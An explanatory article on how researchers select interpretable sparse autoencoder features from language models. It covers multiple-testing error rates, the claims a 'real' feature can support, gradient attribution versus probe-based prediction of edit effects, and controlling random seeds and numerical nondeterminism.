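# Reproducible and statistically sound selection of interpretable features from neural networks

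## What feature selection is and how it goes wrong

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the work is a search for features, meaning directions or units inside the network that stand for something a person can name: French text, a legal term, a negative opinion. A search typically begins with tens of thousands of candidates and ends with the few that the researcher writes up. Feature selection is the procedure in between. (In ordinary statistics the phrase means choosing input variables for a predictive model, and several of the tools carry over.)

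With enough candidate features, some will match any concept by chance. The procedure also involves many choices, some made at random and some by the researcher's judgement, so a second careful researcher may select different features.

### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. Many neurons do not stand for a single concept, despite the hope that each would. The same neuron may be active on several unrelated kinds of text.

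The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction of its own instead of a neuron of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where the $f_j$ are feature directions, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and almost all the coefficients $a_j$ are zero for any given input. So many directions cannot all be at right angles, but they interfere little as long as only a few are in use at once.

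A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to recover those directions from the activations alone. Its encoder computes $z = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, a list of mostly zero values that is much longer than $x$. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which documents an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses "latent" for the learned unit to avoid confusing it with the conceptual feature that the model is supposed to contain. A selection has to establish whether a given latent corresponds to a feature.

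Training minimises the squared reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of active latents small. The common variants differ in the function $\sigma$ and in the penalty:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and penalises the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking them.
- TopK keeps the K largest scores for each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
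- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes every score below it and penalises the count of active latents (L0), so that the count varies from token to token.

None of these losses measures whether the directions are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions used far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent. These failures occurred on data built to obey the superposition hypothesis exactly, so a good reconstruction of real activations is weak evidence that any particular latent matches a true direction.

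### From activations to a short list

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gives a short example of a complete feature selection, searching for latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

Feature selection starts with collecting activations, which means choosing a model, a layer, a site within the layer and the text to run through the model. Enkhbayar ran Pythia on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and took the residual stream (the vector to which each layer adds its output) after layer 3. Chance partly determines which sentences end up in such a sample. Because a sentence has many tokens, researchers also have to choose whether to use the last token's activations or the average or maximum across tokens.

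The next step is to train the dictionary, which involves choosing the type of autoencoder, its width (the number of latents), its sparsity, the training text, and a seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders at three sites in every layer of five models, with widths from about 16,000 latents to a million and targets of 10 to 150 active latents per token. There is no rule for choosing among these settings; *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) calls the choice of K in TopK autoencoders an open problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn substantially different features. Enkhbayar downloaded a ready-made autoencoder with 32,768 latents, which saves a great deal of computing but means accepting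 the choices someone else made in training it.

Filtering cuts the candidates down to a manageable number. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because the statistical method needed more sentences than candidates. This removed more than 98% of the latents before any were tested, and it favours latents that are often active. A latent that responds to one rare kind of complaint would probably be removed, however specific it was. This risk appears real, since even among the latents that passed the filter, the third strongest in the final selection was active on only about 5% of the inputs.

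Scoring gives each remaining latent a number for how closely it follows the label. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) lists the usual scores as correlations, differences between class means and separate statistical tests for each latent. These scores may rank the latents differently. Enkhbayar fitted a classifier and compared each latent's weight with that of a synthetic copy (a knockoff). The copies are drawn at random, so the score also depends on chance.

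After scoring the features, the researcher keeps those that pass a threshold, such as the top ten or everything with p below 0.05. Enkhbayar chose a threshold to target a false discovery rate of 10% and kept 129 of the 512 latents.

To describe a latent, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a label for it. The label depends on how many passages the reader sees and whether they include any on which the latent is only weakly active. A label written by a language model also depends on the prompt and on random sampling of the output.

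In the last step, validation, the researcher checks the latent and its label on data that played no part in choosing them, or changes the latent and observes the effect on the model's output. The change can be ablation (removing the latent's contribution) or steering (adding a multiple of its decoder direction). Guo and colleagues fixed their candidates on 7,063 prompts and made all their measurements on another 1,755. Enkhbayar reports 77.4% accuracy for a classifier, but this was on the sentences used to train it, so it is not validation in this sense. The researcher again has to decide how to divide the data and what result would count as a failure.

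Suppose that each of these seven steps offered only three defensible options. There would be 3⁷, or 2,187, ways to run the same search.

### Reproducibility, replicability and robustness

"Reproducible" has no agreed meaning, so a claim that a selection is reproducible is clearer when it states what was held fixed. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* notes that researchers have proposed contradictory definitions. A usable set of terms comes from SCORE, a large American project that tested published findings in the social and behavioural sciences and reported in April 2026. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the terms and the results.

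Reproducibility means that the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. A selection of latents is reproducible if running the same code with the same model weights, text and seeds selects the same latents. Of 143 papers whose analyses the SCORE teams re-ran, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Where the original researchers had shared both data and code, the figures were 77% and 91%. Interpretability studies have similar problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which used an automated evaluator to re-run such studies, found frequent failures from missing software packages and mismatched array shapes. In one case the evaluator obtained 0.72 for a measure that the original write-up gave as 0.66. The gap appeared in all three runs, so random variation is an unlikely cause. Small errors in a write-up can also make a study harder to reproduce. Enkhbayar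 describes the 32,768 latents as 8 times the model's hidden dimension, but that dimension is 512 in Pythia-70M, which makes the factor 64. A reader who relied on the stated factor instead of the name of the release would look for the wrong autoencoder.

A result is replicable if asking the same question of new data gives a similar answer. Results about latents can also change without new data, because dictionary training is random and a new seed can change the candidates even when every activation stays the same. In SCORE, 49% of 164 papers replicated by the most common criterion. The average effect was a correlation of 0.10 in the new data, compared with 0.25 in the originals. We should expect effects to shrink like this whenever researchers pick results partly because they look large, as they do when they rank latents.

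Robustness means that other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. SCORE had at least five analysts reanalyze each of 100 papers in their own way. Of the reanalyses, 34% gave an effect size close to the original, though 74% led to the same conclusion. These rates are for social science papers from 2009 to 2018, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for neural networks.

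In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested the robustness of interpretability results for circuits, which are subnetworks that supposedly carry out a task, rather than for autoencoder latents. The task, performed by GPT-2 small, was to work out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. Mahale crossed seven kinds of analytic choice, taking every option from published code, which made 15,840 combinations. A fixed program then turned each resulting circuit into a plain claim about where in the network the behaviour sits and how spread out it is.

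Two combinations picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. Using a single evaluation metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Using a single seed reduced it by about 0.1 percentage points.

That last figure calls for caution because the seed in Mahale's study only determined which prompts were sampled, and changing it did not involve any retraining. The study also covers only one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit, so the remaining ones disproportionately used one of the four metrics. The comparison still shows that fixing a seed, which makes a result reproducible, may do almost nothing to make it robust.

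### Error rates

Three statistical terms help describe the role of luck more exactly. Each candidate has a null hypothesis, the statement that it lacks the property claimed for it. In the sentiment search this could be "the latent's activation has the same distribution on positive and negative sentences". A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a common confusion that the American Statistical Association warns against in one of the six principles listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, which here means the probability that the search picks up a latent that really has the property.

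These terms concern one test at a time. For a whole search, suppose that the researcher selects $R$ candidates and that the null hypothesis is true for $a$ of them. Those $a$ are false discoveries. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* defines three quantities from these counts:

- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that $a$ is at least 1, so that the list contains any false discovery at all.
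- The false discovery proportion is $a/R$, the share of false discoveries in the list actually obtained (zero if the list is empty).
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that proportion over repetitions of the whole procedure.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR because controlling the FWER is often stricter than the purpose requires. Someone screening chemicals for a possible drug can accept some false leads, as long as they don't overwhelm the confirmatory work that follows, and much the same is true of screening latents. The two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, because every discovery is then false. Otherwise the FDR is never larger than the FWER, and it is often much smaller.

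A false discovery rate (FDR) of 10% limits the average proportion of false discoveries over many repetitions, so the proportion in a single set of results can be higher. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers using the method can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the FDR doesn't support that claim. The 129 latents might include 5 false discoveries or 30.

### Thirty-two thousand tests and a dead salmon

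Suppose an autoencoder has 32,000 latents, none of them related to sentiment, and we test each one at the 0.05 level. When a null hypothesis is true, its p-value falls below 0.05 one time in twenty, so we would expect 32,000 × 0.05 = 1,600 false positives. If the tests were independent, the count would fall between about 1,520 and 1,680 in most repetitions. Correlation between latents doesn't change the average, but it makes the count vary more.

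In 32,000 independent tests of latents that have no real effect, the smallest p-value is about 0.00003 on average. A researcher who reported only the latent with the smallest p-value, alongside a few well-chosen sentences, would have a persuasive result that was due to chance.

Even when the dictionary contains some real features, most of the features a search selects can be false discoveries. Suppose that 100 of the latents follow sentiment and the tests have a power of 80%. The search picks up 80 of them, along with about 1,595 of the others, so roughly 95% of the list is false. A stricter threshold of 0.001 would still let through about 32 false discoveries and would lose some of the 80 real ones. Multiple-testing corrections set the threshold according to the number of candidates.

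Neuroscientists encountered the same problem earlier, and their standard cautionary example is a brain scan of a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues first presented the demonstration in 2009 and describe it in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They placed the salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical scan, and the analysis tests each voxel for a change in signal while the photographs are on display.

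The researchers used a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel and required at least three adjacent active voxels, a common safeguard against noise at the time. They found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they repeated the analysis controlling the FDR or the FWER at 0.05, no active voxels remained, and none appeared at 0.25 either.

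The fish demonstration mattered because the uncorrected analysis was in regular use, even though it was already known that running many tests produces false positives. Bennett and colleagues counted 260 fMRI studies of the relevant kind in the journal *NeuroImage* for 2008, and 67 of them had reported results without correction. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had done so. False positives in fMRI tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, and a cluster looks like a brain region. Latents can be correlated too, so a handful that all appear to track sentiment may be one chance result counted several times.

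Bennett and colleagues distinguish this problem from another that correcting for multiple tests does not fix. If researchers select voxels for their high correlation with a task and then report the correlation from the same data, the figure will be too high, because the selection favours voxels where noise raised the correlation. A latent's score is inflated in the same way when the same data are used to select the latent and to score it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a harder problem than the salmon study did. Correcting for multiple tests removed the apparent activity in the salmon's brain, but several incompatible explanations of a neural network may fit the same activations equally well, and adjusting the p-values does not help researchers choose among them.

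## Deciding what a selected feature is supposed to show

The number of false discoveries in a list of selected latents depends on which null hypothesis the researcher chose, and calling a feature "real" doesn't specify one. Enkhbayar, for example, presents the 129 latents selected for sentiment as genuine computational features. But the test only compared activations with labels, without changing anything inside the network, so it could not show that the network uses those latents to compute anything.

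A selected feature can be "real" in at least five senses, each with its own null hypothesis. Below, $Z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $Z_{-j}$ the activations of all other candidates, and $Y$ the label; $\perp$ means "is independent of".

- Association: the latent's activation varies with the label. Null: $Z_j \perp Y$, so the activation has the same distribution whatever the label.
- Added information: the latent helps to predict the label even for someone who knows every other latent. Null: $Z_j \perp Y \mid Z_{-j}$.
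- Effect: changing the latent changes the model's output. Null: a specified edit $\Delta$ to the activations $H$ leaves the output $F$ the same on average, $\mathbb{E}[F(H+\Delta)-F(H)]=0$.
- Description: the words attached to the latent are right. Null: on new text, the description predicts the latent's activation no better than a description written for some other latent.
- Learning: the latent reflects something the network learned in training. Null: its score comes from the same distribution as the scores that the same search produces on a network with random weights.

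A researcher testing for an effect also has to choose an edit, such as ablation or steering, because the two can produce different results for the same latent. Testing a description requires choosing a rival description to compare it with, and testing whether a feature was learned requires choosing which kind of random network to use as the comparison.

The choice of label matters too. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) point out that when $Y$ is the model's own output, a test for added information will reject the null for every input, however trivial, given a large enough sample. The null is false because a neural network's output is an exact function of its inputs, and changing any input changes the output at least slightly. The same problem arises for latents if the researcher uses the model's output instead of a human label. Burns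 and colleagues propose a different null for when $Y$ is the model's output. They replace the feature with random draws from a plausible distribution and test whether the actual output is more extreme than the outputs after replacement.

### Two nearly identical latents

Suppose a dictionary contains two latents, A and B, that are active on exactly the same film reviews. Out of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, both latents are active on 400 of the positive reviews (80%) and 100 of the negative ones (20%), so each is strongly associated with sentiment.

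A is active on all 500 reviews where B is active, so it cannot help separate the 400 positive reviews among them from the 100 negative ones. It cannot help on the other 500 reviews either, because both latents are inactive on all of them. The same holds with A and B exchanged. Neither latent adds information to the other, so both null hypotheses of no added information are true.

If the latents are not exact copies, the added information is small instead of zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, measure it by leaving a variable out and recording how much the squared prediction error rises. In a linear model the rise is

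$$\psi_j = \beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big],$$

the square of the variable's coefficient times the variance that the other variables cannot predict. Suppose that the outcome depends on A alone, with a coefficient of 1, and that A and B each have a variance of 1. Then $\psi_A = 1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between them. That is 0.36 at a correlation of 0.8 and only 0.02 at 0.99, although A is the only variable that matters. The simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) show the same pattern with 2,000 observations: leave-one-out importance picks out the right variable at a correlation of 0.2 and shrinks for that variable at 0.8.

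Shapley values, a popular alternative, average a variable's contribution over all subsets of the other variables, so duplicates get equal credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that this can lead to the opposite error, where a variable gets a large share of the credit just because it copies variables that matter, even though the outcome does not depend on it. They conclude that no measure is perfect.

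Overlap of this kind is common in sparse autoencoders. Guo and colleagues selected latents in four language models and estimate that, for a typical one, the rest of the activation linearly predicts about 99% of the variation along its decoder direction.

Of the five claims, association holds for both A and B. The claim of added information is false for each latent alone but true for the pair, because dropping both would lose what they carry about sentiment. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) defines the goal of variable selection as finding the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative. That set is normally unique, but here either A or B alone would do, and no amount of data can decide between them. A description of the text that activates A is exactly as accurate for B. If the claim about learning rests on association scores, it also holds for both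 latents or for neither, because their scores are equal.

The effects of A and B can differ completely. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in which the activation has two entries that are always equal, $H=(X,X)$, and the output is simply the second entry. Across prompts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first entry rises by 1. Editing the first entry alone does nothing. Two latents that are active on the same text could differ in this way if their decoder directions differ and later layers respond to only one of them. If the directions are also close together, an edit to either latent adds nearly the same vector, and the effects should be similar. This fits a finding in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) that latents closely resembling a probe's direction steer the model about equally well. (A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that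 predicts a label or an output from activations.)

A latent can add information about a property without being associated with it, so added information is not a stricter form of association. Suppose one latent equals a review's sentiment plus its length, another equals its length, and length is unrelated to sentiment. The length latent has no association with sentiment, but it adds information because subtracting it from the first latent recovers sentiment exactly.

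In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) use cases like this to work out which causal conclusions each kind of evidence allows. If an experimenter assigns stimuli at random, an association between the stimulus and a brain feature shows that the stimulus affects the feature. If the outcome is a response that follows the brain activity, an association may only mean that the feature and the response share a cause. Added information alone is inconclusive in both settings. For a language model, the text is the stimulus and the answer is the response. Nobody assigned sentiment to the film reviews at random, so even a solid association between a feature and the label could reflect a genre or writing style that tends to go with praise.

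As Candès and colleagues stress, p-values for association are in general not valid tests of added information. The knockoffs that Enkhbayar used do test for added information, at least under assumptions about how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of candidates that missed the threshold are noise or spurious correlations, but that does not follow, because A and B could both miss the threshold.

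### Predicting the effect of an edit

A latent that tracks a concept closely may be useless for changing what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is strongly active on the word "primary". Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22 produced fluent text about hair, although the words that most activated the latent did not overlap with the hair-related words it promoted. Across layers, latents that tracked their input well rarely had a clear effect on the output.

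Guo and colleagues define the quantity that a claim about effects requires. Let $H$ be the activations for a prompt, $F(H)$ the log-probability that the model gives to a specified answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the edit that an intervention makes. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes as each entry of $H$ changes. The intervention attribution is the expected product of edit and gradient:

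$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, while the edit in ablation varies with the latent's activation and is zero wherever the latent is inactive. Computing the attribution of every latent takes only one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients during training) per prompt, whereas measuring the effects directly takes at least one run per latent.

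Guo and colleagues prove that scores computed from observed activations and outputs cannot in general determine the attribution. The argument has four steps.

1. Take the activations of all the prompts in a sample. The differences between them span a subspace $V$.
2. Choose a direction $v$ of length 1 at right angles to $V$. All the observed activations have the same component along $v$.
3. Define a second output function, $F_t(x)=F(x)+t\,v^\top(x-x_1)$, where $x_1$ is one of the observed activations and $t$ is any number. The added term is zero at every observed activation, so $F_t$ and $F$ give the same outputs on the whole sample. Every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient is therefore the same as well.
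4. The two gradients differ by $tv$. An edit of size $\varepsilon$ along $v$ has an attribution that is larger by $\varepsilon t$ under $F_t$. Since $t$ can be any number, the same data fit an effect of any size and either sign.

The argument applies whenever the average edit lies at least partly outside $V$. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, and no group in the evaluation had more than eleven prompts. $V$ therefore had at most ten dimensions, while the activation at a single token had between 768 and 4,096. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$. This figure is partly due to the small groups, since $V$ would grow with many more prompts. The proof also treats $F$ as unknown, although anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient of $F$.

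With unlimited prompts, the usual scores would still differ from the attribution. Suppose that we fit a straight line to the output as a function of a latent's score (the component of the activation along its decoder direction). Multiplying the slope by the average change that the edit makes to the score gives a prediction, the probe-implied change $\rho$. Guo and colleagues' main theorem splits its error exactly into three terms:

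$$\rho-\alpha = s + c - e.$$

- The Stein residual $s$ comes from using the slope of a fitted line in place of the average gradient. If the activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the output is $x^3$, the fitted slope is 1 but the gradient is 3 at both points.
- The omitted-variable term $c$ arises because other parts of the activation vary with the latent across prompts, while the edit leaves them where they are. It accounts for the whole error in the example of two equal entries. It also covers edits at tokens that the probe ignores.
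- The edit-gradient covariance $e$ arises when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together. It is zero for steering but can be large for ablation. Suppose that the activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability, that the output is $x^2/4$, and that we ablate by setting the activation to 0. The edits are 0 and −2, the gradients are 0 and 1, and the attribution is −1. The probe combines an average edit of −1 with a slope of ½ and implies a change of −½.

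### Evidence from four models

Guo and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one public autoencoder at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. They measured all effects on the 1,755 prompts held out from selection. For the selected latents, the attribution of a steering edit was typically 3–5% the size of the probe coefficient. Simulations showed that sampling noise alone could not explain a gap this large.

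They then compared both predictions with what happened when they intervened. For small steering steps, the gradient attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases. This mostly confirms that the gradients were correct, since a gradient is by definition the response to a very small step. Ablation is a harder test because it removes a latent's whole contribution. Among ablations with a nonzero effect, the gradient attribution had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe's prediction did in 17–35%.

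The probe did worse than guessing because it used only the final token of the prompt. Many latents were never active there, so the probe predicted no change for them, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Averaging over tokens almost eliminated these predictions of zero, but the sign still disagreed with the attribution for 16–54% of latents. A better-designed probe would therefore do better than the 17–35% suggests, though a large gap would probably remain.

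The prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" illustrates the difference. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranked first of 39 by a statistical importance score raised this only to 0.353, while ablating the latent that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, with an edit a quarter of the size. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues chose this example by a rule they wrote after seeing the aggregate results. The rule required a case in which selection by attribution had the larger effect, so the example is not evidence of how often the difference occurs.

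Ablating sets of up to ten latents on prompts not used to compute the attributions gives better evidence on selection. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by the importance score from the Turkish example, which accounts for correlation between latents, was less certain. The attribution sets had larger effects in 23 of the 28 combinations, but smaller effects on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference included zero. This comparison was also post hoc.

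Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked latents by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Ablating the shared latents changed 13–27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random latents. When they ranked on half of the data and ablated on the other half, the results for shared and probe-only latents were closer, at 12% and 8.5%.

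Observed activations still helped in that study. Choosing latents by both their activity and their alignment with the probe raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. This makes sense because ablating an inactive latent does nothing.

Arad and colleagues improved steering by discarding latents with little effect on the output. This filtering raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, compared with using their own unfiltered latents. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to scores from an earlier benchmark.

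### Limits of attribution

Attribution is a local, first-order estimate. It assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as at the starting point, which may be false for a large edit. In the $x^2/4$ example, setting the activation to 0 lowers the output by ½ on average, exactly as the probe implies and half of what the attribution predicts. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, steering a selected latent by its maximum activation had an effect that differed from the attribution by more than half of the attribution's size in 4–24% of cases. At five times that distance, the share was 65–74%. The estimate can also fail when edits are combined. For a prompt about Italy's main language, the summed gradients predicted that ablating either of two ten-latent sets would raise the probability of "Italian", but both ablations lowered it.

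The method also needs gradients, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model they can reach only through a text interface. A large attribution does not show that a latent is necessary for a behaviour or sufficient to produce it. A sensible use is to rank thousands of latents by attribution, then make the intended edit, at its intended size, on the few ranked highest.

The table matches each claim to the evidence that can support it.

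| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Association with a label | A test of each latent against the label, with a correction for the number of candidates | A few well-chosen passages |
| Added information beyond other latents | A test that takes the other latents into account, such as knockoffs | A separate p-value for each latent |
| Effect on the output | Ablation or steering at the intended size; attribution by gradient for small edits | Correlations, probe coefficients or knockoff statistics |
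| Correct description | Accurate predictions of the latent's activation on held-out text, including text where it is inactive | A good fit to the passages that suggested the description |
| Learning in training | A clear difference from the same search on random networks | A high score on the trained network alone |

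## Fixing seeds and recording thresholds

Once researchers have decided which claim to test, they need to record the software's random choices and their own cut-offs so that another team can repeat the search.

Software draws "random" numbers using a fixed rule that starts from a seed, so the same seed produces the same sequence. In a search for latents, random numbers can affect:

- the autoencoder's starting weights
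- the order in which it receives the training data
- which texts or tokens end up in the sample
- how the data divide into parts for training, selection and final checks
- synthetic controls, such as knockoffs, shuffled labels and random networks
- the language model that describes the latents, through the passages it receives and the words it samples

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) has a similar list for machine learning in general. It also includes random steps inside the model, such as dropout, which switches off units at random during training.

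### One seed or several

A single seeding command may not reach all of these. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the machine learning library PyTorch, gives separate commands for seeding PyTorch, Python, the numerical library NumPy, and the processes that load data. It is easy to miss one. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, the seed set the starting weights but not the shuffling of the data. All three runs therefore used the same data order, and the reported spread between them left out any variation due to that order.

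A global seed that does reach every source of randomness changes them all at once, so nobody can tell which one made two runs differ. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) separated the sources for an image generator by training the same model repeatedly and scoring each version by how closely the statistics of its images matched those of real ones. With every source varying, the scores averaged 34.7 across 25 training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The standard deviation was 0.34 when only the noise added at each training step varied, 0.29 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.22 when only the data order varied. The effects overlap, since independent contributions of these sizes would combine to about 0.50.

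The overlap seems to be larger in language models. For a model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. With five models per condition, each figure is uncertain by roughly a third, so the ranking is unreliable. Still, fixing the starting weights while letting the data order vary would apparently have removed very little of the variation.

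Giving each source its own recorded seed costs almost nothing, and it lets a second team vary one source while holding the others fixed.

### Why the same seed can give different numbers

Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A graphics processor splits long sums across many cores, and different ways of splitting them produce slightly different totals.

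Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a language model is only generating text, its output varies mainly because the batch size varies, not because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. The batch size is the number of requests processed together, so on a shared server it depends on other users' requests. The programs that do the arithmetic (kernels) normally give identical results for identical inputs, but many of them split sums differently depending on the batch size, which can change the result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of this variation.

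Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

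Numerical precision also affects reproducibility. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across the twelve combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in a common 16-bit format and zero in 32-bit. The two models that were not built for long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. In a long answer, a small rounding difference has more chances to change a token, and the text after that token can then diverge.

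A search that only reads activations from fixed text avoids that build-up, but a latent just below a cut-off in one run may still be just above it in the next. According to PyTorch's documentation, several fast implementations of attention are deterministic when computing outputs but not, by default, when computing gradients. This affects both model training and the attribution scores described earlier. A setting makes PyTorch use deterministic methods, or stop with an error where none exists. Even with this setting, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or hardware.

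Dufour and colleagues retrained their image generator 24 times with every seed fixed. Rounding differences between processors still made the final weights differ by 5–6% of their size, but the standard deviation of the score was only 0.05, compared with 0.44 when the seeds varied. This is only partly reassuring for feature selection, because individual latents could change while the overall score stayed steady. It makes sense to record the precision, batch size, and hardware and software versions, and to save the activations, the list of selected features and their written descriptions, so that a second team can compare its numbers with the saved ones within a stated tolerance.

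### What a fixed seed leaves open

A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't show whether another seed would give the same result. Rerunning Enkhbayar's sentiment search with its original seed, 2025, should produce the same 129 latents, but that would not show whether a new draw of knockoffs selects them too. Results can differ greatly between seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in the seed for their starting weights shared just 30% of their features.

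Researchers have often treated a fixed seed as enough to make results reproducible. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) classified 85 articles on language processing and found that 24 used a single fixed seed, sometimes explicitly for replicability.

Collecting more data for the same run does not reduce the variation between runs either. In the image study, retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from one trained model, and drawing more images reduces only the variation from image sampling. Similarly, testing a latent on ten times as many sentences gives a more precise score for that latent in that dictionary, but no information about other dictionaries.

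### Choosing the best seed

A researcher who tries ten seeds and reports the one with the clearest latents has run ten searches. If no latent has the property being sought, and the searches are independent with a 5% chance of a false positive each, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Readers who see only the reported search cannot correct for the other nine.

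*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates the effect of selecting the best seeds, using 500 real training runs that differed only in their seeds. Each simulation drew ten runs, treated the best three as a new method, and compared them with three runs drawn at random. For ordinary training, the "new method" passed a t-test at the 5% level in 141 of 1,000 simulations, compared with about 50 expected for random picks. It passed in 345 under a looser rule, which requires only that the gap between the averages exceed the sum of the two standard deviations.

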